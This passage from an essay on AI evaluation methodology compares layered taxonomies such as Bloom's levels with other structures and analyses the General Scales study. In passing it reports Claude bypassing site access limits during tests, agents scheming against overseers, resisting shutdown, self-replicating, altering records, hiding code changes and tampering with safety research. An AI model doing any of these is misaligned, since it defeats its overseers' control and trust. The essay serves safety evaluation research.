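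The exploited server is the closest of the four to a category that safety policies already cover. But a policy triggered only by advanced hacking skills would not apply to a model that used a basic flaw without permission. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. In terms of the formula, this removes opportunities but does not change Claude's tendencies.

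Capability tests are still useful. If a system cannot do something even with expert help and many attempts, its tendency to do it hardly matters. Capability is also easier to establish than tendency, because one clear success shows that a system can do something. A tester needs about 3,000 trials without an incident to be 95 per cent confident that a system misbehaves less than once in 1,000 opportunities. The trials must also resemble real use, and a system that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

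Propensities also change with circumstances. In one benchmark that Li and colleagues describe, agents schemed against their overseers in 59 per cent of cases, but in only 3 per cent after the researchers removed one tool. A useful report therefore gives the rate together with the tools, instructions and incentives that produced it, rather than just saying that the model schemes.

Even a category that sounds like a propensity may include tests of capability. Li and colleagues put RepliBench, which measures whether a model could replicate itself, under "autonomy and control" with a benchmark that measures whether models resist shutdown. An average of the two scores would measure neither the ability to replicate nor the tendency to resist shutdown.

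Burnell and colleagues, whose ten faculties are all capabilities, avoid this confusion by calling for separate tools to measure propensities. This separation is reasonable as long as nobody treats a profile of the ten faculties as a safety assessment. A higher capability score can even be bad news for safety. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 is a much better model than GPT-2 but could be more dangerous for the same reason, since GPT-2 could not have helped anybody design a weapon.

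### The cost of testing levels in order

Evaluators can also miss a danger that a layered taxonomy includes if they test from the bottom layer up and stop at the first failure. Wang and colleagues recommend something close to this when they call a professional test invalid for a model that falls short on general reasoning. They argue that a professional mistake might really be a mistake in basic reasoning.

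Evaluators have good reason to be careful when explaining a model's failure, but they shouldn't ignore its successes. If a model does badly at school mathematics but gives useful instructions for making a toxin, its weakness in mathematics doesn't make the instructions less dangerous.

In group A, an invented set of eight systems, an evaluator who stops testing each system at its first failure runs eight tests at level 1, six at level 2 and four at level 3. That makes 18 tests instead of 24, but the evaluator misses two of the three systems that can pass level 3, because those two fail level 1. In group B, where the higher levels do depend on the lower ones, stopping at the first failure takes 19 tests and misses nothing.

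If level 3 is the dangerous one, the evaluator of group A could start there and find all three systems with eight tests, less than half the number needed when working upwards. Going from basic to advanced suits a teacher but may not be the best order for somebody looking for a hazard.

Evaluators do need some order, because they rarely have the time or money to test everything. Expert testers are expensive, and a realistic test of an agent may take weeks to build, so it would be wasteful to do this for every small model. The AI Act also uses a rough filter, normally applying its strictest duties based on the amount of computation that went into a model. Doctors likewise begin with a cheap blood test and keep the biopsy for patients whose results look suspicious.

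Such a filter is only as reliable as the evidence that systems which fail it are safe. The evaluator needs to know how often a system that fails the easy test would pass the dangerous one, which is always in group A and never in group B. Evaluators can estimate this rate by giving the dangerous test to some of the systems that failed the easy one. If 30 of them take it and none passes, the true rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. That may be acceptable if level 3 means writing a good sonnet, but not if it means designing a pathogen.

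When there is no such evidence, evaluators can rank the tests by value instead of by level. The value of a test for its cost is roughly

(chance that the danger exists × harm avoided by finding it × chance that the test finds it) / cost

The first two numbers will often be guesses, but an evaluator who uses the formula has to consider how bad a danger would be. A ranking from basic to advanced does not require this.

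### Starting from a threat scenario

Another way to set priorities is to start with a particular harm and work backwards. One example in Anthropic's scenario of a model that tampers with an organisation's decisions is altering the results of AI safety research. An evaluator can break this into questions that a test could answer. Which records can the model reach? Could it change them without anybody noticing? Does it do so when it has something to gain? Would a colleague check the results? The second question is about capability and the third about propensity, while the other two are about the workplace. A list of mental faculties has no single heading that covers all four.

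In its case studies of agents that act against their users' instructions, Anthropic uses observed behaviour to make such scenarios concrete. Agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. Researchers can then count how often other agents do these things. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta's safety policy also describes specific scenarios, such as an AI system breaking into a well-protected company network from start to finish without human help. But no company in their assessment publishes how likely or severe it considers its scenarios, so outsiders can't tell why it chose them.

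Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also start from scenarios. They collected 12 published scenarios about loss of control and rated each by how severe the harm would be and how hard it would be to stop, which gave them three degrees. "Deviation" causes limited harm that people can easily contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. These degrees are layers too, but they rank outcomes, and the scheme doesn't require a system to cause small harms before it can cause large ones.

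Stix and colleagues think researchers understand too little about which capabilities and propensities lead to loss of control. They therefore advise governments and companies to concentrate on three things people can decide directly: where they use a system, what it has access to and what they permit it to do. If an agent only has to sort incoming emails, its owner can let it read and label them but not delete or send any. The owner can do this without knowing what level the agent has reached on any scale. The approach is weaker for the many agents that need wide access to be useful, and somebody still has to find out how those agents behave.

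Scenarios have the same weakness as the categories they were meant to improve on, because people can only write down the ones they have thought of. Yu and colleagues suggest letting language models invent new tests, watching how groups of agents interact, and giving outsiders a way to submit failures. An evaluator with ten weeks might spend eight on the most serious scenarios and two searching for failures without a list. The report could include a row marked "not tested" for each scenario the evaluator ran out of time to test.

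## What a layered taxonomy must show, and when another structure is better

A list of threat scenarios can help an evaluator plan safety tests, but it won't help predict whether a model can fill in a tax return. That doesn't make the list invalid, since nobody offered it for that purpose. A taxonomy can be valid for one use but not another, so designers who intend several uses have to defend each one separately.

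### Four uses and the claims they need

A layered taxonomy may imply that its categories are distinct, that some rank above others, and that the higher ones both depend on the lower ones and come from them, though few uses need all of these claims.

| Use | Distinct | Ranked | Higher needs lower | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing systems | Yes | Only if the description calls some levels higher | No | Outsiders assign the same labels, and tests of one category agree with each other more than with other tests |
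| Predicting performance on new tasks | Enough to label tasks consistently | Helpful if rank follows difficulty | No | Better predictions on unseen tasks than simpler schemes give |
| Diagnosing failures | Yes | No | Yes, if the diagnosis blames a lower level | Supplying the missing ability repairs the failure |
| Triggering safety measures | Yes, at the cut-off | Yes, by danger | Only if evaluators skip tests | Known error rates at the cut-off, and a link between crossing it and harm |

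Prediction is the weakest requirement for a taxonomy's categories, because a category can predict results without explaining them. A teacher could predict exam results from the colour of each pupil's textbook if the stronger class happened to have the blue edition. The prediction would fail if the school swapped the books between classes. Evaluators should therefore test a taxonomy's predictions on tasks unlike those they used to build it.

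Diagnosis is the most demanding use of a layered taxonomy. Suppose a model gives a patient bad advice about two medicines, and an evaluator blames poor recall. The evaluator can test this by putting the missing fact in the prompt and asking again. If the advice is now right, the diagnosis gains support. If it is still wrong, the fault probably lies elsewhere, however the taxonomy orders its levels.

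None of the four uses depends on the claim that higher levels come from lower ones. That claim would matter to a developer who hoped to teach a model to evaluate arguments by training it only to recall facts.

### A test procedure

A laboratory might want to use two of Bloom's levels to diagnose failures in a model that checks prescriptions. It could test the levels in seven steps.

1. State the claims. The laboratory claims that remember and evaluate are different levels, and that a model can't judge a prescription without being able to recall the relevant fact about the drugs. It makes no claim about how either ability develops.

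2. Write definitions that outsiders can apply. "Requires deep thought" leaves too much to taste. A pharmacist who has never met the designers can check a definition such as "asks for a verdict on a decision, and doesn't state the drug fact that settles it".

3. Label the questions blind. The labellers should see neither the intended level nor any model's results, and the laboratory should publish their kappa. Labellers who know that models fail a question may be tempted to call it "evaluate", and scores will then fall from one level to the next because of the labelling.

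4. Build pairs of questions on the same content. Grapefruit juice raises the amount of the cholesterol drug simvastatin in the blood. The remember question asks what the juice does. The evaluate question describes a patient who drinks a litre of it a day and asks whether the doctor was right to double the dose. Both ask for a short written answer, so the format doesn't change with the level.

5. Decide in advance which result would refute the order. The damaging cases are pairs in which the model judges the prescription correctly, for the right reason, but can't recall the fact. Some will be accidents. If a trial run suggests that a model slips on 3 per cent of the facts it knows, the laboratory might announce that a rate of 8 per cent would count against the claim. A model that passed 120 evaluate questions would then need ten damaging cases, and accidents alone would produce that many less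 than 1 per cent of the time. A Guttman coefficient can summarise the pattern, but it can't replace a rule fixed beforehand.

6. Repeat the test on models from several developers. Models from one family often share training data, so they may also share an oddity that has nothing to do with the levels.

7. Compare predictions. The laboratory predicts the results on new questions three times: from the levels, from a flat list of topics and from one overall difficulty score. If the difficulty score does just as well, the levels aren't needed for prediction, even if they passed every other test.

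A laboratory that only wants to check that its exam tests more than recall can stop after the third step. One that wants to attribute failures to a lower level needs to do more than the listed steps. If the pairs produce no damaging cases, the model may just be strong at both levels, so the laboratory should also supply facts the model lacks and see whether its judgements improve.

### The General Scales study

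*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to build a taxonomy that predicts performance. It replaces levels such as "remember" and "evaluate" with 18 scales for rating a question's demands. Eleven scales cover abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal expression and working out what other people think, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes to answer. The paper separately rates how hard it is to guess the right answer.

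Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+, and each level has a description and three example tasks. Every question gets a rating on every scale. A puzzle about what follows from "all A are B, some B are C" might get 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions, drawn from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. People needed between half an hour and an hour to rate 50 questions on a single scale, so rating every question on every scale by hand would have taken roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours. To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale, with three people on each question, and then discussed their larger disagreements until they settled them.

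The agreement index is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when their ratings vary as much as random ones. The researchers averaged 0.83 with each other before the discussion, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 with the ratings they settled on. These scores are good, but on a six-point scale, two raters who always differed by one level would also get about 0.83. The raters had also helped to create the scales, so their agreement doesn't show that outsiders could apply the definitions.

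What the levels mean is less certain than the agreement about them. As a rule of thumb, Zhou and colleagues wanted about a tenth as many people to be able to answer questions at each level as at the level below, so that roughly one person in ten could answer a level 2 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. They did not test this on people, and one of their examples fits it poorly. In the Sally-Anne task, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this task may be level 4 for understanding other minds, yet most children can do it by about the age of five.

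#### Reading a capability from a curve

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues group the questions by natural science rating and plot the share the model gets right at each level. They leave out any question rated higher on another scale, because the model might fail it for a different reason. Then they fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's capability is, in effect, the level where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

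For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, 3,785 questions remained and the curve crossed at 4.3, meaning that the model would get about half the questions at that level right, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. This is a modest standard, and a hospital that needs a model to be right 99 per cent of the time would have to look at much lower levels.

Unlike an average, the capability score doesn't depend on the mix of questions. Llama answered about 62 per cent of the test questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would lower that average to below 40 per cent, but the success rate at each level wouldn't change, so the capability score would stay at 4.3. The capability score also doesn't depend on which other models take the test, unlike the factors that researchers extract from the scores of many models.

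*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, describes weaknesses in the method. If a model with a capability of 6 in formal science and 1 in natural science fails a question rated 4 for formal science and 3 for natural science, the cause is almost certainly its weak natural science. But the method counts the failure against the model's formal science, where the demand is greater, and leaves the question out of its natural science curve.

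Capability scores above level 5 also rest on an assumption. The questions stop at that level, and Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) explain in the supplement to the *Nature* version of their paper that they fit the curve as if success fell to zero at level 20. A score of 7 is therefore an extrapolation. This now affects the strongest models, since *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* reports that the best of 21 models have passed level 5 in all ten groups of scales.

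The same analysis makes a rough comparison between models and a hypothetical pupil, using 183 questions from an international test of 13- and 14-year-olds. This pupil can answer every question that at least a fifth of real pupils got right, and no others. Models overtook the pupil between mid-2023 and mid-2024 wherever a comparison was possible. Real pupils are less consistent, but the exercise shows how researchers could relate the levels to human performance.

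#### What the ratings predict

Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict which questions each of 15 models would get right. They trained a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, on the ratings and on each model's past successes and failures. They measured its predictions by AUROC, the probability that the forest gave a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly a better chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5.

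The published version added comparisons with simpler schemes. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones. (The captions for new tasks and new benchmarks seem to have been swapped in the supplement, so the columns here follow the reference figures printed beside the results.)

| Basis for prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
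| All the ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| A language model trained on the questions' text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Bloom's levels and one difficulty score | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| One difficulty score | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Bloom's levels | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| A flat list of six kinds of task | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

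The full set of ratings did best on new material, which is the harder and more important test. Bloom's levels were only slightly better than the flat list on new benchmarks, and adding them to the difficulty score improved it by less than 0.01. Three features unrelated to higher or lower thinking predicted success better than Bloom's levels did.

This is good evidence against using Bloom's levels to predict a model's performance. It is weaker evidence about layers in general, because 18 ratings carry far more information than one level, and a flat list with as many ratings might have done well too.

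The result for the single difficulty score deserves more attention than Zhou and colleagues give it. GPT-4o produced this score from a one-line prompt asking it to rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, the score achieved about four fifths of the full set's improvement over guessing.

The advantage of the full set also varied between models. For the nine of the 15 models that don't write out their reasoning before answering, a simple average of the results on new benchmarks is 0.77 with all the ratings and 0.68 with the difficulty score. For the six reasoning models, it is 0.70 and 0.69, and for two of those six the difficulty score was slightly better. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the extra ratings may add less today than the overall averages suggest. Zhou and colleagues instead attribute the smaller advantage to their collection having too few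 very hard questions to reveal where strong models fail. New questions at level 6 and above would help to settle which explanation is right.

The most useful scales also differed between model families. Logical reasoning was the second most useful rating for predicting the Llama models' results and the fifth for OpenAI's models, but it wasn't among the top ten for the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Zhou and colleagues reasonably conclude that a short list chosen on one set of models may work poorly for another. That caution also applies to their own six ratings, which they picked after seeing which were useful.

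#### Levels of degree, with some kind mixed in

Each of the 18 scales is meant to measure how much of one demand a task makes. Zhou and colleagues do not rank logical reasoning above verbal expression or claim that either needs the other. Within a scale, they expect only that success falls as the demand rises. The levels therefore differ in degree, and most of the objections to the pyramid's order do not apply to them.

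Even this weaker expectation can fail. When Zhou and colleagues looked at the questions where each scale made the greatest demand, success fell as the rating rose on every scale but spatial reasoning, 17 of the 18. They attribute the exception to a shortage of suitable questions, but the scale's examples suggest another possible explanation. Predicting where a ball will land in a light wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complicated machine is level 5. The second task may require a different ability more than extra spatial reasoning.

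Another scale, for critical thinking, runs from simple recall to high-level critical thinking, which is close to Bloom's order. Numbering the levels doesn't turn a change of kind into a change of degree. By the designers' rule of thumb, about a hundredth as many people could answer a level 4 question as a level 2 question, so the numbers don't show that level 4 is twice as demanding.

The ratings are well suited to describing benchmarks. For example, they show that a set of civil service exam questions presented as a test of logical reasoning also requires most other abilities to a considerable degree. They are not yet suited to triggering safety measures, because they measure capabilities, not propensities. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the study's co-authors, calls extending them to propensities a particularly exciting next step.

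### From test questions to jobs

An employer who wants to know whether an AI system suits a job has no set of rated questions to work from. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues adapted the method to this problem in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026). Three of the five researchers had also worked on the General Scales study.

They started with 18 capabilities and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate more than 19,000 questions for the capabilities they required. They then used the ratings to cut the list, which few designers of taxonomies do. They dropped two capabilities because the two models' ratings hardly agreed. They merged the other 16 into eight because questions that required one often required another, which made it hard to tell which was responsible for a failure.

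Their model compares capability with demand by the logarithm of a ratio:

margin = log(θ/δ) = c − d

Here θ is the system's capability and c is its logarithm, while d is the question's demand level and δ = eᵈ is its difficulty. Each extra level makes a question about 2.7 times as difficult. With one demand and no other adjustment, a system with c = 3 has a margin (c − d) of 1 on a level 2 question, which gives it a 73 per cent chance of success in the model. The chance falls to 50 per cent at level 3, where the margin is 0, and to 27 per cent at level 4.

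Most questions make several demands, so the model has to combine the margins. Suppose a system has a margin of 2 for language and −1 for planning. If strengths fully make up for weaknesses, the average margin of 0.5 gives a 62 per cent chance of success. If only the weakest ability counts, the chance is 27 per cent. Prunty and colleagues use a formula in between, which gives 41 per cent. Because this formula uses all the demands at once, it is less likely than the 50 per cent method to attribute a failure to the wrong ability.

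The scales have not been validated against people's performance. In a test on 20 simulated systems with known capabilities, the model recovered both the shape of each profile (a correlation of 0.92) and its overall level (0.98). But the same model was used to generate the simulated answers and to analyse them. The paper acknowledges that the test therefore shows that the calculation works if the model is right, but doesn't show that real systems behave as the model assumes.

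Recovering the overall level also depended on estimating one shared adjustment for all the systems. With a separate adjustment for each, the correlation fell to 0.12. A system's level therefore depends partly on which other systems researchers analyse with it. Zhou and colleagues had set out to avoid this dependence.

410 employees chose the five most important activities in their jobs. For each activity, they picked five capabilities and divided 100 points among them. The points measure how important a capability is to the work, not how much of it the work demands. For example, reading an address correctly is vital to a delivery driver but takes little skill. Prunty and colleagues therefore present their suitability scores as a way to compare systems and choose candidates for a trial, not as the chance that a system will do the job properly.

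When six systems were scored on 18 work activities, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on every one and Gemini 3 Flash came second. An employer choosing between the six could have picked the same winner from a single overall score. The capability profiles were more useful for finding weaknesses that the systems shared, such as planning actions and reasoning about objects. But the estimate for keeping track of unseen objects was closely tied to the estimate for another capability, so the questions may not separate the two.

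### Alternatives to layers and what they cost

| Structure | Best suited to | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flat list | Checking that tests cover every category | No information about difficulty |
| Separate scales | Predicting results and comparing strengths | Many ratings, and no overall winner |
| Network of prerequisites | Diagnosing failures | An experiment for every link |
| One continuous scale | Tracking progress | No information about which ability is missing |

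A flat list is the easiest structure to defend, because its designers only have to show that people can tell the categories apart. The European Code of Practice uses a flat list of capabilities and propensities, which works well as a checklist. Google DeepMind's protocol has a flat list of ten faculties but scores each one separately, so its designers also have to justify the scales.

Separate scales need thousands of ratings, and the scales tend to overlap. In the General Scales study, the rating for learning and abstraction was so closely correlated with some others that few questions could distinguish them. Six ratings also predicted results on new benchmarks almost as well as the full set. A designer can therefore start with a few scales and add another only when it improves predictions on new material.

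In a network of prerequisites, an arrow runs from one ability to another only where there is evidence that the second needs the first. Layers can imply many more dependencies. Fang and colleagues propose three abilities in the bottom layer, five in the middle and six at the top. If every ability needed all those in the layers below, there would be 63 separate dependencies. Fang and colleagues don't read their scheme that way, but a reader who saw only the diagram might. A network could include the suggested link from theory of mind to moral reasoning and leave out the other 62 until somebody had tested them.

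The drawbacks of a network are that each arrow needs its own experiment, the arrows may differ between models, and the whole is harder to draw and remember. It is still the best choice for an evaluator who has to explain failures, because one arrow can be wrong without invalidating the whole scheme.

A single continuous scale doesn't explain a system's performance. METR's time horizon, for example, is the length of task that a system completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* grants that this measure is easy to understand and independent of the other systems tested, but objects that it reduces every kind of difficulty to one. The objection is fair, though it may not matter to a forecaster who only wants to know how fast AI is improving. An employer whose system keeps losing track of instructions needs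 to know more than the length of task it can manage.

Layers remain the right structure when the order holds by definition or has survived a serious test. For example, a robot whose task is to grasp an object and then cut it must, by definition, be able to grasp it. Designers can also use layers for only part of a scheme. They might rank safety precautions by strictness but keep the abilities that trigger them in a flat list.

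### Keeping a hierarchy for teaching

A simple hierarchy can be worth keeping even if it fails most of these tests. Baškarada and Koronios would keep the knowledge pyramid because so much of the information systems literature relies on it that a student who had never seen it would struggle to follow. Bloom's levels are also already familiar to teachers, and a teacher who notices that nineteen of a quiz's twenty questions test recall can improve the quiz without settling whether evaluation depends on memory.

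Bernstein defends the pyramid as a way to help people ask questions. Because Ackoff put the terms in order, Bernstein could reverse it and ask what the opposites of knowledge and wisdom are. The answers, which included misinformation, error, ignorance and stupidity, did not form a neat chain or pyramid. A hierarchy can thus start a useful inquiry even if the result isn't another hierarchy.

Both defences have limits. Familiarity is a reason to keep teaching an old scheme, but the designer of a new ranking of AI abilities can't appeal to decades of literature that uses it. Students who learn the ladder as fact may later rely on it to set a safety threshold or decide which tests to skip.

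Agarwal's experiments suggest that the hierarchy can also mislead teachers into spending most of the term on its lowest level. The levels are a better guide to the variety of questions a course should include than to the order in which to teach them.

A lecturer can address some of this by drawing the ladder and asking the class for an example of someone who has reached a high level without the one below it, such as a native speaker who can't state the rules of grammar.
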